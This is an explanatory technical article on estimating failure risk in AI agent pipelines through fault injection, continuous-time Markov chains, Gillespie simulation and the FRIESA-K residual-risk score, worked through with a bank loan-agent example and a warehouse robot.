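# Probabilistic Fault Injection for Estimating Failure Risk in AI Agent Pipelines

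## What is probabilistic fault injection?

Probabilistic fault injection is a method of estimating how likely a system is to fail. An analyst introduces a fault at one chosen point, in a mathematical model of the system or in the system itself, and computes or counts how often the whole system fails within a set time or number of steps. Engineers have injected faults into circuits and programs since the 1970s. Researchers now apply the method to pipelines of AI agents, in which language models carry out a task in stages, call software tools and pass their results to the next stage.

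Researchers use "probabilistic fault injection" in two senses. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses it for a program that makes a running agent's tool calls fail at random, each with a default probability of 20%. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026), Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues inject faults into a simulated mathematical model without running an agent. The two procedures measure different things, so a figure from one cannot replace a figure from the other.

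### A loan-document pipeline

Suppose a bank handles loan applications with a pipeline of four agents. The first reads the applicant's file, the second extracts figures such as income and debts, the third checks them against the bank's lending policy, and the fourth acts on the result by approving the loan or writing to the customer. Karim and colleagues use a similar banking agent as one of their two cases.

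Suppose a payslip in the file is badly scanned, and a monthly income of 2,400 goes into the record as 7,400. The bad scan is the fault, the wrong figure is the error, and the bank's approval of a loan that its policy forbids is the failure. These terms are standard in computer engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error.

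The labels depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the extraction stage is treated as a system in its own right, it fails when it passes on a wrong record, and that record is an external fault for the policy check. The simplest convention is to use "failure" only for the pipeline as a whole and "stage error" for anything wrong inside it.

Many errors never become failures, and Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons. First, the system's structure may contain redundancy, intentional or not. For example, a bank statement elsewhere in the file may show the true income. Second, the system may never need the wrong value as it runs, or may overwrite it before it causes a failure. If the applicant would have qualified on 2,400 anyway, the decision is still correct.

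A failure path is the ordered sequence of components and failure modes through which a fault leads to a failure. In the banking case of Karim and colleagues, a corrupted record or prompt enters the data, distorts the agent's decision logic, coincides with a delayed review and leaves the bank's external workflow in the wrong state. The same fault could take another path, such as into a letter that quotes the wrong income to the customer, and an analyst would estimate that path separately.

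A failure probability also needs a horizon, the time or number of steps within which failure counts. A pipeline with a 0.1% chance of wrongly approving each application has about a 63% chance of at least one wrongful approval in a thousand, if the applications are independent. Karim and colleagues set the horizon for their banking agent at 0.75 seconds, which they describe as a short operational window, not the full period over which a bank would audit such a system.

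### Where the method comes from

In the earliest hardware experiments, in the 1970s, engineers simply shorted connections on a circuit board and watched what happened. Programmers in the same decade used bebugging, or error seeding, in which someone secretly added known bugs to a program for testers to find. Gerald Weinberg, who described the idea in *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, wanted it mainly for training and motivation. He took it from an air-defence radar system that showed its operators artificial targets to keep them alert.

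In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM turned seeding into a statistical method for estimating how many bugs a program contains. Suppose testers find 80 of 100 seeded bugs and 40 real ones. If they also catch 80% of the real bugs, the program started with about 50 of them and about 10 remain. If seeded bugs are easier to find than real ones, the estimate will be too low.

Hardware methods became more elaborate. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) describes laboratories that exposed chips to heavy-ion radiation in a vacuum chamber, and software tools that flipped bits in memory. Later engineers injected failures into the messages between networked services and eventually into production systems, a practice called chaos engineering. The motive has changed little. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent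 on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live deployment.

Mills's estimate also has a weakness that persists in later work, which is that injected faults may not resemble real ones. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of fault injection in the cloud software OpenStack, cautions that a bug useful for testing does not necessarily represent the faults left in production code. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 160 papers and code repositories and found discrepancies between the faults that existing tools can simulate and the failures that AI systems suffer in practice.

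### Live injection and model-based injection

In live injection, an experimenter alters something in a running pipeline. For the loan agent, the experimenter could intercept the record between extraction and the policy check, change 2,400 to 7,400, and let the remaining stages run. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on pipelines that retrieve documents before answering a question. The injector changed the input or output of a single stage, and every later stage worked from the faulty material as it would in practice. The researchers used only questions on which the original run had been free of faults, so they could more safely attribute later problems to the injection. Some injections produced no observable fault because the pipeline absorbed them.

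An experiment like this measures the conditional probability that the pipeline fails, given a particular fault at a particular point. It can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to include in a model. It cannot measure how often the bank's payslips are misread in normal use, because the experimenter sets that rate in the test. Hsueh and colleagues make the same point about older systems, where injection covers only the faults that engineers emulate and does not yield a mean time between failures. Testing an accidental fault is also no substitute for testing an attack. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) includes an explicit warning that its single, benign fault shows nothing about an adversary who chooses the fault.

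Model-based injection does not require a running agent. The analyst lists the pipeline's possible states, such as "record correct", "record wrong and unnoticed", "error caught" and "loan wrongly approved", and assigns a rate or probability to each move between them. The analyst then starts the model in "record wrong and unnoticed" and computes the chance that it reaches "loan wrongly approved" before the horizon. The model is usually a Markov model, in which the chance of each move depends only on the present state.

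This takes few resources and works before anyone has built the system. It also lets a bank compare two safeguards on paper or study a period far longer than any test. But the result depends entirely on the analyst's assumptions. If the analyst assumes that the policy check catches 90% of wrong incomes, more computation will not reveal that the real check catches 60%. The result also leaves out any failure path missing from the model. Hsueh and colleagues say that simulation in general relies on simplified assumptions and on fault distributions fixed in advance.

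Avižienis and colleagues call modelling and testing complementary, because a model needs data that testing or failure records can supply. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, worked out how to join the two, combining experimental results on how a system handles faults with a description of how often faults occur. In its simplest form, for a single type of fault, the link is one multiplication:

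P(failure from this fault) = P(fault occurs) × P(failure, given the fault)

If one file in 200 contains a misread income, and 80% of misread incomes lead to a wrongful approval in live injection tests, then the pipeline wrongly approves one application in 250 for this reason. The one-in-200 rate has to come from the bank's own records, and it is often harder to measure than the 80% because natural failures are infrequent and conditions in the field vary.

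### The simplest estimate: multiplying success rates

An analyst with no model and no injection experiment can still make a rough estimate from the success rate of each stage. If the stages fail independently, the probability that all of them succeed is the product of their separate success rates:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A pipeline of four stages that each succeed 98% of the time has a success probability of 0.98⁴, or about 0.922. With ten such stages, the probability falls to 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.817, so the pipeline fails on more than one task in six. Small changes in the stage success rate matter a good deal. A ten-stage pipeline succeeds 90.4% of the time when each stage has a 99% success rate, but only 59.9% of the time when each has a 95% rate.

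Treating the product as the success rate of a real pipeline assumes that stages are independent, that the pipeline never recovers from errors, and that every stage error is fatal.

Independence is doubtful when one language model runs several stages or when all of them depend on the same poor scan. Avižienis and colleagues call faults with a common cause related faults. Related faults can make the pipeline's actual failure rate lower or higher than an estimate that assumes independence. If the same 2% of files defeat all ten stages, the pipeline succeeds on the other 98%, compared with 81.7% if the stages fail independently. Shared causes do harm when one stage is supposed to check another. Suppose extraction is wrong in 2% of files and an independent check misses one in ten of those errors, so 0.2% of files pass with an error. If the check always misreads the same smudged digits as the extraction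 stage, the full 2% pass.

Recovery can change the result even more. The injector in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* allows up to three retries after an injected fault, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the share of calls with a lasting fault drops from 20% to 2.1%. Over ten calls, the chance of finishing without a lasting fault is about 81% with retries and 11% without them. These success rates are set in the injector's code, but a real agent's rates could be quite different.

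Live experiments contradict the assumption that every stage error is fatal. Zhou and colleagues applied 15,882 communication faults to multi-agent systems, and 80.2% of the affected runs failed, so about one in five still completed its task. If four in five stage errors were fatal in the ten-stage pipeline, its success rate would be 85.1% instead of 81.7%.

The product rule is therefore a reasonable first estimate, though it probably overstates the risk of failure in a pipeline with working checks and retries. It is least reliable where those checks share the weaknesses of the stages they check.

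### Random runs and uncertain rates

A formula for the failure probability can become unwieldy when a pipeline includes retries, checks and delays. Monte Carlo simulation replaces the formula with repeated random trials. For the ten-stage pipeline, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each stage and records a stage error if the number exceeds 0.98. One pass through all the stages is called a trajectory. After 5,000 trajectories, the fraction that failed is the estimate of the failure probability. Adding a retry means adding one more random draw, which is much easier than deriving a new formula.

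The number of failures will vary from batch to batch because individual runs are random. With a true failure probability of 18.3%, a batch of 5,000 trajectories should contain about 915 failures, and 95% of batches will give an estimate within about 1.1 percentage points of the true value. Running more trajectories makes the estimate more stable, but the outcome of any single loan application still depends on chance.

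Parameter uncertainty, by contrast, arises because the analyst does not know the true rate. Someone new to the town does not know whether the bus is late one day in ten or one day in three. If the 0.98 in the pipeline example came from 100 test files with two errors, a standard 95% confidence interval for the stage's success rate runs from about 0.93 to 0.998. If all ten stages have the same rate, the pipeline's success rate could be anywhere from roughly 48% to 98%.

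Running more trajectories at 0.98 does not narrow that range. It only estimates more precisely what would follow if 0.98 were right. To show uncertainty about the rate, the analyst has to draw a new plausible rate for each repetition and recompute the result. For their banking agent, Karim and colleagues report both a point estimate, obtained by fixing every input at one value, and a distribution from 5,000 trajectories over uncertain parameter values. The width of such a distribution depends on the ranges the analyst chose for the inputs, and only better data on the stages can justify narrowing those ranges.

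## How is the probability of failure by a deadline computed?

Multiplying stage success rates gives the chance that every stage of a task succeeds, and one minus that product is the chance that at least one stage fails. This calculation does not include time, so it cannot give the chance of failure within the next four hours. Calculating that requires a model of how long errors last and how quickly they do damage. Analysts usually use a continuous-time Markov chain, as Karim and colleagues do for both of their cases.

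### States, rates and the starting point

A continuous-time Markov chain has a list of states. The system is in exactly one of them at any moment and can jump to another at any time. For each possible jump, the analyst supplies a transition rate, which is the chance of that jump per unit of time. At a rate of 0.2 per hour, the chance of a jump in any one minute is about 0.2/60, or one in 300. Over a whole hour the chance is 18% rather than 20%, because a system that has already left the state cannot leave it again. A rate can also exceed 1. A rate of three per hour means an average wait of 20 minutes.

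Suppose the misread income has just entered the loan agent's record. Either a check or a person corrects the record, or the bank approves a loan that its policy forbids. The model needs three states: error present, failed and contained. If an uncorrected error leads to a wrongful approval at a rate of 0.2 per hour, and the bank's checks contain errors at a rate of 0.8 per hour, the rates fill a small table:

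| From | To: error present | To: failed | To: contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error present | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contained | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This table is the chain's generator matrix, also called a Q-matrix. Suhov and Kelbert (2010), in *Continuous-time Markov chains*, define it as a matrix whose off-diagonal entries are zero or positive, whose diagonal entries are zero or negative, and whose rows each sum to zero. The −1.0 is therefore the negative of the total rate of leaving the error state. The other two rows contain only zeros because those states are absorbing, meaning that a run that enters one stays there.

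The analyst must choose which states are absorbing, and this choice determines which probability is computed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an agent that alternates between benign and violating behaviour, and treats only an irreversible catastrophe as absorbing. It defines the agent's first breach of its risk limits as a separate event. Suppose the loan agent sends a letter quoting the wrong income at hour one and the bank corrects it at hour three. A calculation based only on the state at hour four will count that run as a success. To find the probability that the letter is sent at all, the analyst must make "wrong letter sent" absorbing.

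In this model, injecting the fault means starting the run with the error already in the record. Modeling a run that starts with a correct record would also require the rate at which errors arise.

A small model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the starting state can matter. It counts steps instead of hours, so it uses probabilities per step instead of rates. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails irreversibly with probability 0.05. These figures are illustrative, not measured. If contaminated runs never recover, starting contaminated instead of clean lowers the chance of surviving 100 steps from 0.11 to 0.006. If they recover with probability 0.25 per step, it lowers the chance only from 0.64 to 0.54.

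### Escalation against containment

The three-state loan model has an exact formula. Let a be the rate at which an error escalates to failure and b the rate at which the bank contains it. The error is still present after s hours with probability exp(−(a+b)s), since either event would have removed it. Multiplying that by a gives the rate of failure at that moment, and adding up the contributions from time 0 to time t gives:

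P(failure by t) = a/(a+b) × (1 − exp(−(a+b)t))

The fraction a/(a+b) is the chance that escalation comes before containment if there is no deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that one of the two has happened by time t.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 per hour, the probability of failure within four hours is 0.196. If b falls to 0.1 per hour, the average wait for containment rises from 75 minutes to ten hours, and the probability of failure within four hours rises to 0.466. The eventual probability of failure is higher, because 30% of errors are still present at hour four and two-thirds of those will go on to cause a failure.

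A shorter horizon makes the two controls look much more alike:

| Horizon | Failure probability, b = 0.8 | Failure probability, b = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.044 | 0.048 | 1.09 |
| 1 hour | 0.126 | 0.173 | 1.37 |
| 4 hours | 0.196 | 0.466 | 2.37 |
| No deadline | 0.200 | 0.667 | 3.33 |

Containment takes time to work. Without it, the failure probability at 15 minutes would be 0.049, so neither control has reduced the probability much by then. A bank that compared the two over 15 minutes might reasonably choose the slow one if it were cheaper, but over four hours that choice would more than double the number of failures. Karim and colleagues include a ratio of this kind in their risk score as a measure of control effectiveness, so the score also depends on the horizon.

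With a horizon of 0.75 seconds, they compute a catastrophe probability of 0.506 for a warehouse robot and 0.223 for the banking agent. A sub-second horizon makes sense for a robot that must stop before it hits someone, and they describe the main question as "whether containment outruns escalation". The banking figure is harder to interpret. For 22.3% of runs to reach catastrophe within 0.75 seconds, the model must contain at least one state from which catastrophe follows at a rate of at least 0.34 per second, or about once every three seconds. In a three-state chain with that rate, adding a reviewer who takes a minute on average to contain an error would lower the probability only from 0.223 to 0.222. A 0.75-second horizon therefore shows almost none of the benefit of human review, which might be large over a working day.

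### The assumption that only the present state matters

All these results rely on the Markov assumption that the future depends only on the current state, not on how long the process has been there. The waiting time in each state must therefore follow an exponential distribution, which, as QuantEcon's *Continuous Time Markov Chains* explains, is the only distribution on the positive numbers for which the time already waited doesn't help predict the next jump.

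For the loan agent, this means that an error nobody has noticed for three hours is as likely to be contained in the next hour as a new one. That is doubtful, because an error that three hours of checks have missed is probably hard for them to find. Suppose the bank contains half of its errors at a rate of 1.4 per hour and the other half at 0.2. The average rate is still 0.8, but the probability of failure within four hours is 0.262 instead of 0.196.

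Another reason for doubt is that when a language-model agent fails and tries again, the failed attempt usually remains in its context window, the text the model reads before its next action. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) treats this as contamination of the retry, which a model of single attempts leaves out. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports a related effect within a run. The probability that a step was off the canonical path, the route successful runs normally take, rose by 22.7 percentage points when the previous step was also off it.

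An analyst can often account for history by including it in the states. "Extracting figures" can become two states, "first attempt" and "retry with a failed attempt in context", each with its own rates. The hard and easy errors in the bank's records can also have separate states. The chain then satisfies the Markov assumption more closely, but the analyst has to estimate more rates, often from few examples. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits step-by-step chains to recorded agent runs, includes a test of whether the latest state is enough to predict the next one or the state before it also matters.

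### Solving larger chains with a matrix exponential

Most chains are too large for someone to derive a formula by hand. Karim and colleagues define states by operating condition (safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered or catastrophic) and by whether that condition is observable. They count ten states, although pairing every condition with both observable and unobservable would give twelve. Some states can lead back to earlier ones, so a run may reach the same outcome by many routes.

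The general solution uses the generator matrix Q and covers all those routes at once:

P(t) = exp(Qt) = I + Qt + (Qt)²/2! + (Qt)³/3! + …

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The entry in row i and column j of P(t) is the probability that a system starting in state i will be in state j at time t. The analyst reads the entry in the row determined by the injected fault and the column for the failure state. If several absorbing states count as failure, the analyst adds the entries for those states in that row.

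In the loan example, multiplying Q by itself gives −(a+b)Q, so every later term in the series is a multiple of Q. The series adds up to I + Q × (1 − exp(−(a+b)t))/(a+b). The entry of this sum from "error present" to "failed" is the formula given earlier.

Durham University's lecture notes *Continuous time Markov chains* derive the rule P(t+s) = P(t)P(s) for these tables, so the four-hour table is the 15-minute table raised to the sixteenth power. The analyst can also multiply tables when rates change at a known time. Suppose the bank's reviewers go home one hour after the error appears, and containment drops from 0.8 per hour to zero. The analyst multiplies the table for the first hour by a table for the next three hours that uses the new rate. The failure probability is 0.292, compared with 0.196 if the reviewers stay.

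A small chain with known rates therefore needs no simulation. Standard software computes the matrix exponential of a ten-state chain almost instantly, and the result has none of the sampling error that simulation would introduce.

### Gillespie's algorithm, step by step

Where direct calculation is impractical, the standard way to simulate a continuous-time chain is the stochastic simulation algorithm. Daniel Gillespie developed it for chemistry, where molecules react at random and their numbers change one reaction at a time. He derived the procedure in *A General Method for Numerically Simulating the Stochastic Time Evolution* (1976) and applied it to several chemical systems in *Exact Stochastic Simulation of Coupled Chemical Reactions* (1977). In a failure model, the pipeline's jumps between states replace the reactions.

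One trajectory works as follows:

1. Set the clock to zero and put the model in the injected state.
2. Add up the rates of all jumps out of the present state. Call the total R. If R is zero, the state is absorbing, so stop and record the outcome.
3. Draw a random number r₁ between 0 and 1, and set the waiting time to (1/R) × ln(1/r₁).
4. If the waiting time would carry the clock past the horizon, stop and record that no failure occurred in time.
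5. Otherwise, move the clock forward. Draw a second random number to choose the next state, giving each possible jump a probability equal to its rate divided by R. Return to step 2.

The logarithm in step 3 comes from the exponential distribution. The chance that nothing happens for a time w is exp(−Rw). Setting this equal to r₁ and solving for w gives the formula.

In the loan model with fast containment, R is 1.0 per hour, so if r₁ is 0.30, the wait is 1.20 hours. If the second random number is 0.15, it falls in the first fifth of the range, which represents escalation, so the trajectory ends in failure after 72 minutes. In another trajectory, r₁ might be 0.01, for a wait of 4.6 hours. This is longer than the four-hour horizon, so the trajectory ends with the error still present and does not count as a failure by the deadline.

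Gillespie also gave an equivalent version that some readers may find easier to understand. The computer draws a separate waiting time for every possible jump and carries out the jump with the shortest one. Whether escalation or containment happens first therefore depends on which has the shorter waiting time. This version needs one random number per possible jump, so the version with two random numbers is more efficient when there are more than three possible jumps.

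The waiting time must be random. Gillespie discusses a 1974 scheme by Bunker and colleagues that chose the next reaction at random but always used the average waiting time. That can be a reasonable approximation in a chemical system with many reactions, but it fails for a single pipeline with a deadline. In the loan model the average wait is one hour, so no trajectory would finish within 15 minutes, and the estimated probability of failure by then would be zero instead of the correct 0.044. Another option is to divide time into small fixed steps, but this is exact only as the steps shrink towards zero, and smaller steps require more computation.

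### How many trajectories are enough?

The fraction of trajectories that fail by the horizon is an estimate of the model's true probability p. The typical distance between the two is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

where N is the number of trajectories. With p = 0.196 and N = 5,000, the standard error is 0.0056, or about 0.006. About 95% of batches will give an estimate between 0.185 and 0.207. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many trajectories.

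Chemists often need far fewer runs; Gillespie suggested that three to ten would usually give an adequate picture of a chemical system. One run may follow thousands of molecules, so it already averages over thousands of random events. A trajectory of the loan model follows only one error, so 5,000 trajectories are most like a single chemical run with 5,000 decaying molecules, for which Gillespie derives the same binomial spread.

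Comparing two controls can require more simulated trajectories than estimating one failure probability. At the 15-minute horizon, the failure probabilities are 0.044 with fast containment and 0.048 with slow containment, a difference of 0.0039. With 5,000 independent trajectories for each control, the standard error of the difference is 0.0042, so slow containment will often appear safer. Making the difference twice its standard error would take about 23,000 trajectories for each control. Computing both probabilities with the formula avoids this sampling error and requires no trajectories.

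### When simulation is worth the cost

Simulation becomes useful when a pipeline has too many states for a matrix calculation. If each of ten stages can be in one of four conditions, the pipeline has 4¹⁰ states, or just over a million. Its generator matrix would have about a trillion entries, though most would be zero. Simulating a trajectory requires only the current state and the rates out of it, so the computer never has to build the matrix.

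Engineers faced this problem in physical systems before agents existed. In *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models*, Nagy, Graics and colleagues (2020) analysed an electronic power-steering unit with two microcontrollers, each with three sensors. Each sensor could work, shut down or drift, meaning it kept reporting but gave wrong values, so the six sensors alone have 729 combinations of conditions. If two of a controller's sensors drifted, they could outvote the good one and make the car steer itself. Nagy and colleagues turned to simulation partly because of the number of states and partly because the rates of rare faults differed by more than four orders of magnitude, which can make iterative numerical solutions ineffective. Simulation also has trouble with rare faults, since most ordinary trajectories never encounter one, and they note that it then needs special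 sampling methods.

Simulation is also useful when delays do not follow an exponential distribution. Suppose a reviewer corrects every error in a loan record exactly 75 minutes after it enters the record. The average delay is the same as in the fast-containment example, but the probability of failure within four hours rises from 0.196 to 0.221. In the exponential model, the bank catches some errors within minutes, which never happens under this schedule.

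An analyst can keep the Markov chain and approximate such a delay by splitting it into stages. Two exponential stages averaging 37.5 minutes each, such as waiting for a reviewer and then completing the review, give a failure probability of 0.209. More stages bring the result closer to 0.221 but add states to the chain. In a pipeline with several queues, timeouts and scheduled checks, it is usually easier to draw each delay from its own distribution and simulate the events in time order.

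Rates may also change during a run in ways the analyst can't schedule in advance. For example, a review team may contain errors more slowly as its backlog grows, and the backlog depends on how many errors have already occurred. If the backlog changes only when an event occurs, the simulation can recalculate the rates after each event, as Gillespie's method does when the number of molecules changes. If a rate changes continuously between events, the waiting-time formula in step 3 no longer holds, and the analyst has to use one that accounts for the changing rate.

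The main drawback is computing time, which Gillespie notes grows roughly in proportion to the number of events simulated. If a modeled agent retries a tool call every second for a month, each trajectory contains about 2.6 million retries, and 5,000 trajectories contain about 13 billion. An analyst can avoid most of that work by replacing each burst of retries with a single jump, if the details inside the burst do not affect the chance of failure.

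## How does a failure path become a residual-risk score?

A Markov chain gives the probability that a fault leads to catastrophe before a deadline. A bank deciding which safeguards to pay for also needs to know how often the fault occurs and how much a catastrophe would cost. Karim and colleagues combine these quantities into a score for residual risk, the risk that remains with controls in place.

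The method uses a vocabulary called CPSAINT to describe a failure path and a formula called FRIESA-K to turn that description into a residual-risk score. DSN's *Conference Program* (2026) lists the paper in a workshop session on 22 June at DSN, a conference on dependable computer systems. According to DSN's *CRAI 2026* (2026), the workshop was meant to encourage engineers to break agent workflows into modules they can analyse, with explicit interfaces and fault boundaries.

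### Layers, failure modes and valid paths

CPSAINT divides a system into seven layers. The examples in this table are illustrations:

| Layer | Warehouse robot | Loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical state | Position and speed | The paper payslip |
| Sensors | Cameras | The scanner |
| Data | Map of obstacles | The income record |
| Compute | Route planning | The policy check |
| Actuators | Motors and brakes | The tool that releases a loan |
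| Environment | Nearby workers and shelves | The bank's other systems |
| Time | When a stop command arrives | When a reviewer sees the file |

Time has its own layer because a correct message can still cause harm if it arrives late.

An analyst writes each step of a path as a layer and a failure mode. CPSAINT has five failure modes, and the banking agent's path uses three of them:

(data, corruption) → (compute, corruption) → (time, delay) → (environment, coupling abuse)

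In the last step, coupling abuse means that the error spreads through the agent's connection to the bank's external workflow. The warehouse robot's path runs from sensors through data, compute and time to the actuators, and ends in a collision or unsafe movement.

A propagation relation specifies which layers can pass an error to which others, and a path is valid if the relation includes every step. For example, a path straight from the robot's cameras to its brakes is valid only if the relation links those two layers directly. This rule excludes paths that the system's structure makes impossible, but it doesn't identify paths the analyst forgot. Karim and colleagues write their paths by hand and leave automatic extraction from system designs to future work.

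Two analysts could also describe the same incident differently. One might treat a misread payslip as a sensor failure because the scanner caused it, while the other might start the path at the corrupted record. Both paths could be valid, but the scores would differ if the analysts assigned them different rates.

### The FRIESA-K formula

The score for a path is:

R = (F × Rᵢ × E × S × A) / K

- F is the frequency of integrity failures on the path.
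- S is the severity of the loss.
- A is amplification, a multiplier that enlarges the loss.
- Rᵢ and E are two further multipliers in the numerator.
- K is control effectiveness, the probability of catastrophe without added controls divided by the probability with them.

When Karim and colleagues write out a path, S, A and E also stand for sensors, actuators and environment, so the two uses are easy to confuse.

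The analyst finds K by solving the Markov chain with and without the added controls, starting from the same injected fault and using the same horizon. A K of 1 means the controls have no effect, and a K of 2 means they halve the probability of catastrophe. The analyst therefore has to state how quickly a control detects or contains an error, which is better than rating the control "strong" or "weak".

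In the loan model, suppose misread incomes enter the bank's records 50 times a year and each wrongful approval costs the bank 20,000. If the other multipliers equal 1, the formula's numerator is 1,000,000. The probability of failure within four hours is 0.551 without containment and 0.196 with fast containment, so K is 2.80 and the score is about 357,000.

### The warehouse robot and the banking agent

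Karim and colleagues use a horizon of 0.75 seconds in both of their cases. Three rows in the table below are calculated from their published figures. Multiplying the catastrophe probability with controls by K gives the implied probability without controls. Multiplying the score by K, then dividing by severity and amplification, gives the product of the other three inputs. This last calculation ignores the observability penalty, which they describe as negligible at this horizon.

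| | Warehouse robot | Banking agent | Robot ÷ bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity, S | 1,800,000 | 900,000 | 2.00 |
| Amplification, A | 1.65 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| F × Rᵢ × E (arithmetic) | 1.32 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Control effectiveness, K | 1.527 | 1.339 | 1.14 |
| Catastrophe probability with controls | 0.506 | 0.223 | 2.27 |
| Catastrophe probability without added controls (arithmetic) | 0.773 | 0.299 | 2.59 |
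| Catastrophes prevented per 1,000 injected faults (arithmetic) | 267 | 76 | 3.5 |
| Residual-risk score | 2,563,283 | 966,412 | 2.65 |

The robot's score is 2.65 times the bank's. Severity and amplification, which experts assigned, account for a factor of 2.64. The robot's slightly larger frequency product and its larger K almost cancel out, so almost none of the difference comes from the Markov calculation.

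Karim and colleagues attribute the robot's higher score partly to its "steeper hazard rates", the rates at which it moves towards catastrophe. Those rates affect the main part of the score only through K, unless the analyst also used them to choose another input. The robot's K is larger than the bank's, which lowers the robot's score relative to the bank's. The robot is more than twice as likely as the bank to reach catastrophe, but the formula does not use that probability directly.

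They also varied the strength of all the controls together. As controls got stronger, the robot's score fell more steeply than the bank's because the robot's containment and recovery rates respond strongly to extra control in the model. A separate plot shows both scores rising linearly with F, but the formula guarantees that result, so the plot checks the calculation and doesn't show how agents behave.

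Karim and colleagues also weakened one control at a time. Weak response and weak detection raised the robot's score most. For the bank, weak detection raised the score most, while weak response and weak recovery raised it only modestly. A bank should hesitate to cut its review team on the basis of those modest increases, because a human reviewer can do almost nothing within 0.75 seconds.

Changing one control at a time can also hide how controls depend on each other. Suppose a bank detects 90% of errors and successfully responds to 90% of those it detects, so it contains 81% of errors. If either rate falls to 50%, containment drops to 45%, a loss of 36 percentage points. If both fall to 50%, containment drops to 25%, a loss of 56 points. Adding the two separate losses would give 72 points, which is too high because an error that nobody detects never reaches the response team.

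### What a ratio leaves out

Because K is a ratio, it has the same value when the probability of catastrophe falls from 0.9 to 0.45 as when it falls from 0.002 to 0.001. The first reduction prevents 450 catastrophes per 1,000 faults, and the second prevents one.

The formula can even rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose one loan agent has a good built-in check, so its probability of catastrophe is 0.02 before the bank adds a control and 0.01 afterwards. Another agent has no built-in check, and adding a control cuts its probability from 0.9 to 0.09. If their numerators are equal, the first agent's score is five times as high because its K is 2 instead of 10, even though the second agent is nine times as likely to cause a catastrophe after the controls are added.

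This happens because something is missing from the numerator. The expected loss from a fault is its frequency, times the probability of catastrophe with controls, times the cost. The probability with controls equals the uncontrolled probability divided by K, so:

expected loss = frequency × uncontrolled probability × cost / K

FRIESA-K gives this result if one of its numerator inputs carries the uncontrolled probability. The loan example left that probability out, so it gave a score of 357,000 when the bank's expected annual loss is about 196,000. The error also changes with the horizon:

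| Horizon | Failure probability without containment | With fast containment | K | Score | Expected annual loss by the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.049 | 0.044 | 1.10 | 907,000 | 44,000 |
| 4 hours | 0.551 | 0.196 | 2.80 | 357,000 | 196,000 |
| No deadline | 1.000 | 0.200 | 5.00 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

As the horizon lengthens, failures become more likely, but the score falls because containment has more time to take effect. The score matches the expected loss only when there is no deadline, in which case an uncontained error is certain to cause a failure.

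In the two published cases, another input could already include the uncontrolled probability. The product F × Rᵢ × E is 1.15 times as large for the robot as for the bank, while the uncontrolled probability is 2.59 times as large. The product could therefore include that probability only if the rest of the product were about 2.3 times as large for the bank as for the robot. That is possible, but the formula doesn't require it. If the product leaves the probability out, multiplying each score by it would raise the ratio of the robot's score to the bank's from 2.65 to about 6.9.

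The problem disappears when a bank compares controls on a single path, from the same fault and over the same horizon. The uncontrolled probability is the same for every option, so the control with the highest K also leaves the lowest probability of catastrophe. Karim and colleagues want to compare, for example, better detection in the data layer with better containment at the actuators. The score can be used for this if the rates are right, but using it to rank a robot against a banking agent is much harder to justify.

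### The penalty for time that nobody can observe

An agent can avoid catastrophe even when its owners can't tell what it is doing. If a bank's logs are incomplete, reviewers may be unable to work out why the agent approved a loan or whether the record was already wrong. Karim and colleagues account for this by adding a separate governance-observability penalty to the FRIESA-K score. The penalty is outside the fraction, so good containment can't shrink it by raising K.

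In its simplest form, the penalty for a horizon τ is:

R_gov = w_gov × ∫₀^τ P(degraded and unobservable at time s) ds

The integral is the average time a run spends in degraded states that nobody can observe. The weight w_gov reflects how much the analyst cares about that time. Karim and colleagues set w_gov to 0.35 for the robot and 0.90 for the bank.

The penalty is a length of time, but the main score is on the scale of a loss, so the penalty's effect depends on the unit of time. In the loan model with fast containment, an error remains in the record for an average of 0.98 hours during the first four hours. If the bank can't observe any of that time, a weight of 0.90 gives a penalty of 0.88 in hours or about 3,200 in seconds. Either would hardly affect a score of 357,000. In milliseconds, the same penalty would be about 3.2 million, or about nine times the score.

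Both published cases use a setting that normalises the penalty. Dividing the time by the horizon, for instance, would make it a fraction, so the penalty would no longer depend on whether time is measured in seconds or hours. The bank would still need to decide how much loss it considers equivalent to spending 10% of the time unable to observe an error. Until it does, the sum of the two terms has no clear meaning, and it would be better to report them separately.

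The banking case was supposed to demonstrate the penalty, but Karim and colleagues acknowledge that its horizon is too short for the penalty to matter. If they measured the penalty in seconds without further scaling, it could not exceed 0.90 × 0.75, or 0.675, compared with a score of 966,412. Weakening governance detection barely changed the bank's total.

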